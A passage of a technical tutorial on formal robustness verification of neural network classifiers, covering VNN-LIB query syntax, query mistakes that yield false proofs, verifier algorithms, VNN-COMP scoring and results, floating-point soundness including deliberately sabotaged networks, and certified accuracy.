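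The ACAS Xu advisories group naturally because they run in order from strong left to strong right. An earlier method accepted a region if the advisory changed by at most one step, and each successful proof took 7.6 hours on average. Leino and Fredrikson expressed a similar requirement by approving every pair of neighbouring advisories, and certified whole batches of inputs in milliseconds. However, they certified a new network trained on labels copied from one of the public networks, so their certificates do not apply to the original.

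## Writing the query, running it and reading the answer

A verifier needs two files, one containing the network and one containing the query. The query combines the bounds on the features with the negation of the condition on the classes, so any input that satisfies the whole query violates the robustness claim. The verifier searches for such an input. If none exists, the claim is true.

### Turning the claim into a violation

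The robustness claim in the running example requires class 0 to beat both other classes at every input in the box. It fails if either of them draws level with class 0 at a single input:

```
claim:       y0 > y1   and   y0 > y2     for every input in the box
violation:   y1 ≥ y0   or    y2 ≥ y0     for some input in the box
```

Negating the condition turns "and" into "or" and > into ≥ with the two sides swapped. The bounds stay the same, because a counterexample also has to lie in the box.

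In VNN-COMP, the yearly competition between verifiers, every query describes a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues note that robustness therefore has to be written as an "or" over the other classes. But *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) describes the output condition as the safe zone where the network has to stay, which is the property to be proved, not a counterexample to it.

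Suppose someone follows that description and writes "y0 > y1 and y0 > y2" for a verifier that searches for violations. At radius 0.1 the verifier returns "sat" and may give x0 itself as the counterexample, although the claim is true. The same mistake can also produce a false proof, which is worse. If the reference label is class 2 and the query is written the same way, the verifier finds no input in the ball where class 2 wins, so it returns "unsat". The user would take this as proof that class 2 always wins in the ball, although it never does.

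### The query in VNN-LIB 1.0

VNN-LIB uses existing formats for both files. The network is stored in ONNX, a common file format for trained networks, and the query uses the syntax of SMT-LIB, a language for logical problems. This is the running example at radius 0.16:

```
; reference input (0.9, 0.4), label 0, radius 0.16
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
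(declare-const Y_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_2 Real)

(assert (>= X_0 0.74))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 0.24))
(assert (<= X_1 0.56))

(assert (or
  (and (>= Y_1 Y_0))
  (and (>= Y_2 Y_0))))
```

After a comment on the first line, the next five lines declare the two features and the three logits. Numbering starts at 0, so X_0 is the feature x1 and Y_0 is the logit of class 0. The operator comes before the values it compares, so `(>= X_0 0.74)` means that x1 is at least 0.74. The next four lines define the box, with the upper bound on x1 clipped from 1.06 to 1. The last assertion describes the violation, in which class 1 or class 2 scores at least as high as class 0. Each alternative has its own `and`, even with only one condition, because the competition's format is an "or" of "ands".

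A file that one verifier accepts may fail in another. Roy and colleagues explain that version 1.0 has no formal grammar and that developers have built verifiers that accept incompatible variants. The sample query in their paper has no declarations and uses X0 without an underscore.

For images, version 1.0 allows two ways of naming a pixel. The pixel in row 0, column 2 can be X_0-2, or it can have a single running number. Demarchi and colleagues describe the numbering as row-major, which means counting along each row in turn, so this pixel would be number 2. But their formula counts down the columns, which makes it number 56 in a 28 by 28 image. They recommend the row-and-column form, which avoids the problem.

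### What version 2.0 adds

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version in December 2025, and the paper by Roy and colleagues followed in May 2026. The same query now looks like this:

```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)

(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,3]))

(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.74))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[0,1] 0.24))
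(assert (<= X[0,1] 0.56))

(assert (or
  (>= Y[0,1] Y[0,0])
  (>= Y[0,2] Y[0,0])))
```

The first line gives the version, so that software can detect a file it cannot read. The next three lines declare a network f that takes one row of two numbers and returns one row of three. Each row corresponds to one input, and most networks can process several at once. The user links the name f to an ONNX file when starting the verifier. The assertions mean the same as before, but the extra `and` around each alternative is gone, because the new grammar requires at least two conditions inside an `and` or an `or`. With two classes, there is only one rival class, so its condition is written without an `or`.

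The declarations also give each value a type. The type `real` lets a verifier treat the network as computing with exact real numbers, while a type such as `float32` refers to the rounded numbers computers use. A type checker can catch some mistakes before the verifier starts, such as the use of Y[0,3] here, where the network has no fourth class.

Version 2.0 also has a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each query means. A query is satisfiable if some input makes all its assertions true, so it can't be read as a description of the safe zone. Roy and colleagues wrote this definition in Agda, a program for checking proofs, to make sure it is consistent. Someone can still forget to negate the claim, and the definition does not prevent this mistake because the wrong query is also valid.

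Queries can now refer to several networks and to values in hidden layers. Ordinary local robustness needs neither, but a company that compresses a classifier may want to prove that the smaller network agrees with the original on every input in a ball. In version 1.0, people had to merge the two networks into one file first, so they verified a file that they did not deploy.

Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition had a version 2.0 query. The verifiers could read most of these and used the version 1.0 files for the rest, so keeping both versions is still useful. Daggitt lists free parsers for several programming languages, including a Python package. Running a new query through one of them is a quick way to find syntax errors.

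### Generating queries from a readable claim

An MNIST query has 1,568 bounds, so people generate such files with a program. Some tools also do the negation. In the language of Vehicle, the running example could be written like this:

```
@network
f : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [3]

@property
robust : Bool
robust = forall x .
  0.74 <= x ! 0 <= 1.0 and 0.24 <= x ! 1 <= 0.56 =>
    f x ! 0 > f x ! 1 and f x ! 0 > f x ! 2
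```

The exclamation mark selects one entry from a list, and `=>` means "implies". The "and" in the last line is correct because this is the claim itself, which the tool then turns into queries about violations.

The tutorial's MNIST example produces nine queries for each image, which matches the nine rival digits. An image counts as robust only if all nine are unsatisfiable. The tutorial uses the keyword `foreach` to get a separate answer for each image. With `forall`, one non-robust image would make the answer false for the whole data set.

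DNNV uses Python syntax and lets the user write the condition with argmax instead of comparing logits. Its template computes the predicted class of x0 and uses it as the reference label. To use the true label instead, the user replaces that line with the class number. These tools make mistakes in the negation less likely, but the user must still choose the right label and radius.

### How a wrong query yields a false proof

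At radius 0.16, class 1 beats class 0 at the input (0.74, 0.56). This input satisfies the correct query, so a complete verifier will return "sat". But suppose someone writes the two alternatives as separate assertions:

```
(assert (>= Y_1 Y_0))
(assert (>= Y_2 Y_0))
```

All assertions must hold at the same input, so this query describes an input where both rivals score at least as high as class 0. No such input exists at radius 0.16, because class 2 stays at least 0.06 below class 0. The verifier correctly returns "unsat", and the user reports a proof that the classifier is robust at this radius, which is false.

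This mistake can also make a search overestimate the robustness radius. Both rivals first match class 0's score at the same input at radius 0.175, so binary search with this query would give 0.175 instead of 0.15. The error is usually larger with more classes. For a classifier of the ten digits, the "and" query is satisfied only by an input where all nine other digits score at least as high as the reference label, so it misses any misclassification where even one of them scores lower.

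Contradictory bounds, such as those from clipping after normalisation, have the same effect. A copying error can also cause them, for example if someone writes the upper bound of the second feature in the line for the first:

```
(assert (>= X_0 0.74))
(assert (<= X_0 0.56))
```

The resulting proof is vacuous, meaning that there are no inputs to which the claim applies.

A verifier can also return a wrong answer to a correct query. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) describes a bug in an unnamed open-source verifier. During a preliminary step, the verifier checked the alternatives in an "or" one after another. If an earlier alternative was possible but the last one was impossible, it could return "unsat" for the whole query. The running example at radius 0.16 fits this pattern, because class 1 can overtake class 0 but class 2, which comes last,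 cannot. The developers accepted a fix that combines the results for all the alternatives.

### Tests to run first

Three queries with known answers can expose most of these mistakes before the real run.

The first test sets ε to zero, as in the earlier check on the bounds, and keeps class 0 as the reference label. The box then contains only x0, where class 0 has the highest score, so the verifier must return "proved". The second test also uses ε = 0 but takes class 1 as the reference label. Class 1 does not have the highest score at x0, so the verifier must return "violated". The third test returns to class 0 and lets every feature take its full range. The verifier should return "violated", because a useful classifier predicts different classes for different inputs. In the running example, the classifier assigns (0.4, 0.9) to class 2.

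The table shows what a correct verifier would return for each version of the query:

| Query | ε = 0, label 0 | ε = 0, label 1 | Full range, label 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | proved | violated | violated |
| "And" instead of "or" | proved | proved (wrong) | violated |
| Upper bound of x2 copied to x1 | proved | proved (wrong) | violated |
| Claim not negated | violated (wrong) | proved (wrong) | violated |
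| Class c included among its own rivals | violated (wrong) | violated | violated |
| Radius ignored, so the box is always x0 | proved | violated | proved (wrong) |

The wrong label in the second test should be the runner-up, the class with the second-highest logit at x0. Only one class beats the runner-up, so unless there is a tie at x0, an "and" query with three or more classes returns "proved", which reveals the mistake. Using class 2 would hide the mistake, because class 2 has the lowest logit at x0. Both other classes beat it, so the "and" query would return "violated", as expected.

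The second test can also expose the bug in the unnamed verifier. When the label is class 1, the first alternative, that class 0 wins, is possible, but the last, that class 2 wins, is not. The bug would appear only if the verifier used its preliminary step on such an easy query, so repeating the test on a larger box that contains a known counterexample is worthwhile.

### How a verifier finds a proof

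Once the query is correct, the verifier tries to show that nothing satisfies it. Interval arithmetic is enough at radius 0.1, where it puts both margins at 0.1 or more. At radius 0.13 it gives:

```
0.77 ≤ x1 ≤ 1.00         0.24 ≤ h1 ≤ 0.73
0.27 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.53         0.04 ≤ h2 ≤ 0.53

m_1 = h1 − 0.2     ≥  0.24 − 0.20      =   0.04
m_2 = 2·h1 − h2    ≥  2·0.24 − 0.53    =  −0.05
```

The first margin is safe. The bound on the second is negative only because it combines the lowest h1, which occurs only at x1 = 0.77, with the highest h2, which occurs only at x1 = 1. A verifier that stopped here would have to return "unknown".

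One solution is to cut the box in two at the midpoint of x1, which is 0.885, and compute the bounds again for each half:

| Part of the box | h1 at least | h2 at most | m_1 at least | m_2 at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 from 0.77 to 0.885 | 0.24 | 0.415 | 0.04 | 0.065 |
| x1 from 0.885 to 1 | 0.355 | 0.53 | 0.155 | 0.18 |

Both margins are positive in both halves. Every input in the box lies in at least one half, so the claim holds for the whole box.

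This method is called branch and bound. The verifier computes bounds for a region, sets the region aside if the bounds prove the claim there, and otherwise splits it and repeats the process on each part. Radii close to the robustness radius usually need more splits. At radius 0.149, just below the robustness radius of 0.15, the bounds don't prove the claim on the left half, so the verifier splits it again and the proof takes three pieces instead of two.

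### Linear bounds

Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. Linear bound propagation keeps a formula for how each unit depends on the inputs, which interval arithmetic discards. At radius 0.13, both x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 − 1 are positive throughout the box, so neither ReLU changes anything:

```
h1 = x1 − x2
h2 = x1 + x2 − 1
m_2 = 2·h1 − h2 = x1 − 3·x2 + 1  ≥  0.77 − 1.59 + 1  =  0.18
```

This is the exact minimum, found without any splits.

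The method has to approximate when the input to a ReLU unit can be either positive or negative. If this input v runs from l to u, with l below 0 and u above 0, the output lies between two straight lines:

```
α·v  ≤  ReLU(v)  ≤  u·(v − l) / (u − l)       for any α from 0 to 1
```

At radius 0.16, the input to h2 runs from −0.02 to 0.56, so the upper line is about 0.966·v + 0.019. Replacing h2 with this line gives a lower bound of 0.051 on the second margin, slightly below the true minimum of 0.06. The bound is still positive, which proves that class 2 cannot overtake class 0.

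The lower line can have any slope α from 0 to 1. Ladner and colleagues explain that α,β-CROWN uses gradients to search for the slopes that give the tightest bounds and includes the conditions from each split in the bound calculation. It runs these calculations on a graphics processor, which can handle many parts of the problem at once.

A verifier can split either input ranges or ReLU units. Splitting every pixel's range once in a 784-pixel image would produce 2^784 boxes, a number with 237 digits. For such images, a verifier can instead split a ReLU unit into its active and inactive cases, as Marabou does. The unit is linear in each case, so its approximation error disappears. A ReLU network has finitely many units, so the splitting eventually ends, but k undecided units can require up to 2^k cases. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on smaller problems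 and ReLU units on larger networks.

### Reading the answer

At radius 0.2, the bound on the first margin is −0.1. The verifier can try the corner (0.7, 0.6), where the bound is lowest. Class 0 loses there, so the verifier returns "sat" with this input. At radius 0.13, the corresponding corner (0.77, 0.53) gives class scores of 0.78, 0.74 and 0.60. Class 0 still wins there, so the verifier has to keep looking for a proof.

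| Answer | Meaning for the claim | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| unsat | proved | check that the query passed the tests |
| sat | violated | check the bounds and run the network on the counterexample |
| unknown or timeout | neither | allow more time, split the box or try another verifier |

Many verifiers look for a counterexample with an attack before they attempt a proof. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier in the 2026 competition, consists of an attack followed by linear bounds, with no branch and bound. If neither step settles the query, it returns "unknown". In the main track it found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for the winner, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. This suggests that simple attacks find most of the counterexamples that stronger verifiers find, while most of the proofs need more work. (SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, so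 some of the gap may come from speed.)

A long time limit does not guarantee an answer. On a new benchmark of image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 queries, even with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. The share of timeouts was 14% for one of the six networks and between 1% and 7% for the others. Reporting timeouts as violations could make a network look less robust than it is, and leaving them out would hide how many queries went unanswered.

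"Unsat" is also a weaker guarantee from some tools than from others. SobolBox samples the network's outputs and searches for their extremes. It returns "unsat" if the range it has found contains no violation. The true range can be wider, and the tool's developer describes these answers as unsound. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, has a method for larger networks that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. A user therefore needs to know which method produced an answer before calling it a proof.

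### How the competition tests verifiers

The verification competition VNN-COMP has run since 2020. Researchers propose benchmarks, each a set of related queries with their networks, and supply a program that generates the queries from a random seed. In 2025, the teams chose their settings before the organisers published the final queries, but they could still tune a verifier for each type of benchmark. The results may therefore be better than a new user would get. NeuralSAT is one of the few verifiers that run without such tuning.

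The organisers run all the verifiers on rented computers of equal cost. Each query has its own time limit, and the limits for one benchmark may add up to six hours at most. Speed within the limit earns nothing extra. The points are:

| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct proof | 10 |
| Correct counterexample | 10 |
| Unknown, timeout or crash | 0 |
| Incorrect answer | −150 |

One incorrect answer cancels 15 correct ones, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is more than 93.75% likely to be right. Scores evidently cannot fall below 0, since the verifier Agate finished the 2026 competition on 0 points with 955 incorrect answers. The best verifier on each benchmark scores 100 and the others score in proportion to their points, so benchmarks count equally, however many queries they contain.

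These were the leading verifiers in the main track:

| Verifier | Score 2025 | Queries solved 2025 | Score 2026 | Queries solved 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | did not take part | did not take part | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |

The highest possible score was 1,600 in 2025, with 16 benchmarks, and 2,400 in 2026, with 24, so the scores for the two years are not directly comparable. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the 3,373 queries. Its rate on an ordinary test set could differ, since researchers often filter benchmark inputs to remove easy cases. Many of the benchmarks concern properties other than local robustness, such as whether a predicted power flow respects the limits of the grid. Someone who wants to verify a classifier will learn more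 from the results on similar classifiers than from the overall ranking.

Vibecheck, which was new in 2026, came within 3% of the winner's score. Its developers at Stony Brook University had the coding assistant Claude Code write it over two months. Vibecheck and PyRAT had no incorrect answers on record in the main track, while α,β-CROWN had one and NeuralSAT had 94.

These counts only partly test soundness. The correct answer to most queries is unknown, so when two verifiers disagree, the one that returned "sat" must produce a valid counterexample. If it does, the other verifier's proof was wrong. But if no verifier finds a counterexample, a false proof receives full points. The counts also include "sat" answers without a valid counterexample, which are less serious than false proofs. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid.

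Many unproved or incorrect answers can go unnoticed. In 2025, SobolBox received credit for 1,122 "unsat" answers, more than PyRAT, although its method cannot prove anything. The organisers counted 55 of its answers as incorrect in the main ranking, but 437 under a slightly more lenient rule for accepting counterexamples.

Two benchmarks test soundness more directly. SAT ReLU consists of networks built from 100 logical puzzles with known answers, 50 with a solution and 50 without. SoundnessBench contains queries with deliberately hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. A verifier that returns "unsat" for one of these queries is wrong, even if no other verifier finds the counterexample.

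## Whether a proof holds for the deployed program

A network file describes a function on real numbers, and most verifiers prove statements about that function. The program that runs the network computes something slightly different, because computers store a limited number of digits and round the result of almost every operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) therefore distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the real-number function, and practically sound if they hold for the deployed program.

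Differences in preprocessing can change the input much more than rounding does. If the deployed program decodes or resizes images differently from the program used for verification, a pixel can easily change by one grey level, or 0.004. That is about 130,000 times the largest rounding error in storing a pixel value just below 1 in single precision. A proof at a larger radius can cover such differences. For example, if an instrument is accurate to within 0.05 and preprocessing can add another 0.004, a proof at radius 0.054 covers both. Rounding inside the network is harder to allow for, because it doesn't correspond to a change in the input.

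### How rounding changes a margin

Most networks use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision (32 bits) keeps about 7 decimal digits and double precision (64 bits) about 16. Because each addition rounds its result, the order of the additions matters. In double precision:

```
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3  =  0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)  =  0.6
```

If this sum is the logit of class c and another class has a logit of 0.6, class c has the higher logit with the first order of addition and ties with the second.

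The error grows when large numbers cancel. Szász and colleagues use sums like these:

```
single precision:   2^24 + 1 − 2^24  =  0
single precision:   2^24 − 2^24 + 1  =  1
double precision:   2^24 + 1 − 2^24  =  1
```

The first result is 0 because 2^24 + 1 needs one more binary digit than single precision has.

The person who deploys a network rarely controls the order of its additions. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many units, and the split can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. On some systems the order varies between runs.

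In the running example, classes 0 and 1 tie at the corner (0.75, 0.55). Double precision gives h1 as 0.19999999999999996 instead of 0.2 there. A program that computes the logits gets 0.7 for both classes, and the usual tie rule chooses class 0. A verifier that computes the folded margin, h1 − 0.2, gets about −6 × 10^−17, which means class 1 wins. At x0, where the margin is 0.3, an error of this size has no effect. Rounding can invalidate a proof only if the lowest margin in the ball is close to zero, but how close depends on the network, because errors build up over thousands of additions.

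### Wrong proofs from a complete verifier

Complete verifiers are especially vulnerable to this problem because they can prove claims whose lowest margin is barely positive. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for such claims using MIPVerify, a verifier by Tjeng and colleagues. They trained one small network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, and used radii of 0.1 and 2/255 respectively.

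They first darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness. They then used the verifier to find the lowest-margin input in the ball, and made random changes of about 10^−7 to that input until the running program misclassified it. They tried this on 32 images from each data set, with five ways of computing the network's convolutions in the PyTorch library.

The search found a misclassified input inside a supposedly robust ball in 82 of the 320 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. Each of the five methods accounted for at least eight of these. The worst, a fast method called Winograd convolution, makes larger rounding errors and accounted for 32. In the other 238 cases the search found no such input, often because the verifier had run out of time before finding an input close enough to the boundary, so these proofs may be wrong too.

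The incomplete verifier CROWN did better on the same images, proving robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too rough to prove such close cases. These rough bounds protect it only by accident. Jia and Rinard built a small network with two logits, one fixed at 10^−7 and the other produced by a ReLU unit that should always be inactive. CROWN proved the network robust, but in the running program rounding errors could activate the unit and change the class. They found inputs that caused this for all five methods. They also note that an attacker could multiply the logits by 10^7 and limit them to between −2 and 2, so that the scores would look normal.

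### Violations around unaltered images

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, started from unaltered MNIST test images, which are more realistic inputs than specially darkened digits. They moved each image towards another class in tiny steps until the network's prediction changed, and measured the l2 distance covered. They then used a verifier to check whether the network was robust at exactly that radius. The verifier should never certify this, because the ball around the original image contains the misclassified one.

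| Verifier | Network | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | digits 0 and 1 only, one hidden unit | 53 of 2,078 (2.6%) |
| Mixed-integer solver | ten digits, ordinary weights | 1,531 of 9,671 (15.8%) |
| Mixed-integer solver | ten digits, positive weights in the hidden layer | 5,108 of 8,406 (60.8%) |

Jin and colleagues chose the radius at which each proof was most likely to fail, so these rates do not apply to proofs at a customary radius. Rounding errors in the distance calculation may also account for some of the violations, by making an image slightly outside the ball appear to be inside. They checked for this only on linear classifiers. On random ones, the success rate fell from about 50% to about 5% when they required a guaranteed upper bound on the distance to lie within the radius. A similar check on the neural networks could have reduced the figures in the table considerably.

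The results matter most when a binary search is used to find the largest provable radius. By design, such a search ends close to the point where a margin reaches zero, so the last few digits of the radius it finds are not very reliable.

### Networks that change after deployment

Szász and colleagues show how an attacker could exploit rounding. They took an MNIST network and added a unit that computes a sum like 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, whose result depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Further units change the predicted class when the result has the value chosen by the attacker. One such network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision, with the same weights.

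Other versions detect the order of additions. The accuracy of one of them depended on the library, the processor and the number of images processed together:

| Library and processor | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, ordinary processor | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, graphics processor | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, ordinary processor | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, graphics processor | 0.11% | 98.11% |

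The researchers then gave the networks to eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, and asked for proofs around 100 images. A practically sound verifier should have proved none of them. Every verifier passed this test on the network in the table, whose bounds happen to cover the harmful result. But every verifier failed on a network that detects precision, and on another that detects a rare order of additions. (The rare order did not occur in any of the eight deployment settings they tried, so that failure concerns something that could happen but that nobody observed.)

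These networks were deliberately sabotaged, and the experiment does not measure how often an honestly trained network changes its answers in this way. The experiment matters most to a buyer who accepts a network from an untrusted supplier because a verifier proved it robust. A proof obtained in double precision on the buyer's computer would not rule out a backdoor that works only in single precision on the final device.

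### Quantised networks

Quantisation stores a network's weights, and often the values passed between its layers, as whole numbers with few digits. This makes the network smaller and faster, but the rounding is far coarser than in floating-point arithmetic. People often quantise a network after training. If they verified it before quantising, the proof covers a different network from the one they deploy.

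Suppose the network in the running example rounds h1 and h2 to the nearest multiple of 0.1. At the corner (0.77, 0.53), h1 falls from 0.24 to 0.2 and h2 stays at 0.3. The logits are then 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, so class 0 only ties with class 1. A verifier can prove the original network robust at radius 0.13, but the claim is false for the quantised network, whose robustness radius is 0.125. Jin and colleagues cite two earlier studies as evidence that verifiers designed for floating-point networks do not necessarily work for quantised ones.

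The solution is to verify the quantised network itself. The order of additions then no longer matters, because whole numbers give the same sum in any order, provided the total does not overflow. Jia and Rinard suggest a related method for networks that run on floating-point hardware. If every value is a multiple of s0, every weight is a multiple of s1, and the rounding error is less than half of s0·s1, then rounding each sum to the nearest multiple of s0·s1 restores the exact result.

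Quantised networks are harder to verify in theory, as the earlier PSPACE-hardness result shows, and there has been less research on training them to be robust. However, sound and complete verifiers do exist for binarised networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. Such extreme rounding can reduce accuracy, so binarisation suits a system designed for it from the start better than a finished network.

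### Counterexamples that work on only one machine

Rounding can also affect the answer "violated". At VNN-COMP 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a claim on one machine and not on another. They therefore scored the competition twice, first requiring an exact violation and then allowing a tolerance of 10^−6. The number of answers counted as incorrect rose sharply:

| Verifier | No tolerance | Tolerance of 10^−6 |
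|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

Each verifier lost as many accepted "unsat" answers as it gained incorrect ones, so the tolerance overturned 433 "unsat" answers in total. Of these, 382 came from SobolBox, whose "unsat" is not a proof. The tolerance overturned none from α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier.

Some of the overturned answers may have been correct. In the running example at radius 0.1499999, the lowest margin is 0.0000002, so the claim is true. But a check with a tolerance of 10^−6 would accept the worst corner as a counterexample and penalise a correct proof. Ladner and colleagues explain that relaxing the conditions changes the problem, so one verifier can correctly prove the original claim while another correctly finds a violation of the relaxed one.

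The 2026 competition used a stricter rule. A counterexample's input had to satisfy its bounds exactly, and the organisers ran the network on it with fixed software versions. If the outputs also violated the claim exactly, the counterexample could overturn another verifier's proof. If they violated it only within a tolerance of 10^−4, the verifier that reported it still got full points, but the counterexample could not overturn another verifier's proof. This is a sensible way to score a contest, though the organisers acknowledge that their reference run is also rounded and cannot settle the closest cases.

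For a real system, the most useful check is to run the counterexample in the deployed program, on the final hardware and at the usual batch size. If the program misclassifies it, the violation is real. If not, the margin is probably close to zero, and the input still deserves attention because a software update could make the program misclassify it.

The same check can expose a bad proof. Some verifiers can report the input with the lowest margin they found, and an engineer can run that input and others very close to it in the deployed program. This takes little effort and is essentially how Jia and Rinard found their 82 violations. But it is still testing, so finding no error does not confirm the proof.

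### Permission to ignore rounding

In VNN-LIB 1.0, a query could not specify whether it concerned real or rounded numbers. Roy and colleagues explain that in version 2.0, the type `real` explicitly allows a verifier to treat the network as a function on real numbers, even though the deployed program will round. Anyone who chooses this type for a query accepts that the result may not hold for that program. Roy and colleagues allow this because many existing verifiers work this way, and excluding them would have made the standard much less useful.

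The query for the running example in the previous section uses `real`, so an "unsat" answer proves the claim only for real-number arithmetic. If the query used `float32` instead, a verifier would have to account for rounding.

Even a `float32` query doesn't fully specify the deployed computation. VNN-LIB relies on ONNX, the network's file format, to define what the network computes, but ONNX has no formal definition of its operations. A working group began writing one for part of the format in 2024 but had not announced a release date as of the 2026 paper. Until such a definition exists, the query doesn't settle details such as the order of additions, which can change the answer when a margin is close to zero.

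### Rounding outward

A verifier can round outward at every step of its calculations, as recommended earlier for the input bounds, so that the exact result always lies between the computed bounds. When Jin and colleagues did this for random linear classifiers, the success rate of their attack fell to zero. Outward rounding slows the arithmetic and slightly widens the ranges, which can turn a few proofs into "unknown".

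Whether the ranges also contain the deployed program's result depends on how closely the verifier follows that program. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic with outward rounding covers the program's result if the verifier and the program use the same precision and the same fixed order of additions, but that it can miss the result for some sums if the order differs. Winograd convolution or a lower-precision format can therefore invalidate a proof that accounts for ordinary rounding. Jia and Rinard recommend that developers state which implementations their verifier covers. PyRAT's developers partly do this by claiming floating-point soundness for calculations on an ordinary processor.

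Using exact fractions in the verifier would avoid rounding, but the proof would then apply only to a deployed program that also computes exactly. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that did, and they expected exact verification to be too slow.

### Requiring a minimum margin

Another option is to set the minimum lead τ above any possible rounding error. Slightly reducing the proved radius is unreliable. Jia and Rinard reject proving a claim at radius 0.1 and reporting 0.09999 to be safe. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier that still had violations after they reduced the proved radius by 0.1.

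To choose τ, one can start from a bound on the rounding error. For a sum of n terms t_i, a standard bound that holds for every order of addition is approximately:

```
error ≤ (n − 1) · u · Σ |t_i|        u = 2^−24 in single precision
```

If 784 terms have absolute values that add up to 50, the error from adding the terms is at most about 0.0023. A full analysis must also include multiplication errors and carry all the errors through the later layers. The actual error is usually much smaller than the bound, so this method rejects some claims that are true of the deployed program. In the running example, requiring a margin of 0.002 would reduce the largest provable radius only from just under 0.15 to 0.149, but a deep network may need a much larger margin.

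The bound also helps against sabotage. For the sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, it allows a rounding error of about 4, while the exact result is 1. If a network's class depended on that sum, a verifier that accounted for this error would return "unknown" instead of a false proof.

### Checking the verifier

A proof can also be wrong because the verifier has a bug. One remedy is a proof certificate, a record of the argument that a separate and much simpler program can check. For the running example at radius 0.13, part of the certificate could be the linear bound from the previous section, m_2 = x1 − 3·x2 + 1 ≥ 0.18. However the verifier found the formula, the checker only has to confirm that it follows from the network and that the arithmetic is right, which it can do with exact fractions. A certificate for a large network may contain thousands of cases, so producing, storing and checking it takes time.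 It also relies on the query's assumptions, so a correct certificate for a `real` query still doesn't cover rounding in the deployed program. Kaulen and colleagues describe requiring certificates for "unsat" answers as a long-term goal for the competition.

Verifiers can now be tested on problems with known answers. *SoundnessBench* (2024) introduces a benchmark of 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples, hidden by training each network to misclassify chosen inputs while classifying most others correctly and robustly. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, three of the best-known verifiers.

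Ordinary benchmarks are poor at finding such bugs because researchers often remove the inputs on which an attack succeeds. The developers of α,β-CROWN warn that their own benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier, may fail to reveal unsound verifiers for this reason. In another benchmark, they deliberately kept some violated claims, about 18% of the total. Anyone choosing a verifier can run it on *SoundnessBench* first, preferably with the settings and hardware they will use for their own network, since a bug may affect only one of a verifier's methods.

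## From single proofs to a score for a test set

A proof covers the ball around one input, so to describe a whole network, people verify many inputs. The usual score is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust at a given radius.

### What certified accuracy counts

Suppose an engineer draws 1,000 inputs at random from a test set, and the network classifies 900 of them correctly. With the true label as the reference label, a verifier proves the robustness claim for 550 of the 900, finds a counterexample for 250 and returns "unknown" for 100. A separate attack on the same 900 inputs causes a misclassification in 200 cases.

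| Score | Inputs it counts | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | correct without any change | 90% |
| Accuracy under attack | correct, and the attack finds no misclassification | 70% |
| True robust accuracy | correct, and no counterexample exists | between 55% and 65% |
| Certified accuracy | correct and proved | 55% |
| Share of queries proved | proofs divided by queries | 550/900, or 61% |

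The 550 proofs show that the true robust accuracy is at least 55%. It is at most 65%, which would require the claim to be true for all 100 unknown inputs.

If the verifier is sound, the first four scores always run from highest to lowest. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, is never below certified accuracy. This gives an easy check on the verifier. If an attack succeeds inside a ball that the verifier has proved robust, either the proof or the test setup is wrong.

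The share of queries proved has no fixed place in this order because people choose which inputs to count in the denominator. Here it is 550/900, or 61%, because the engineer never sent the 100 misclassified inputs to the verifier. Also leaving out the unknown answers would give 550/800, or 69%, which is higher than the true robust accuracy can be.

Using the predicted label can produce proofs that don't count toward certified accuracy. If the engineer used it for all 1,000 inputs, the verifier might also prove that 40 misclassified inputs keep their wrong class. That would make 590 proofs, but certified accuracy would still be 55%.

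### Unknown answers

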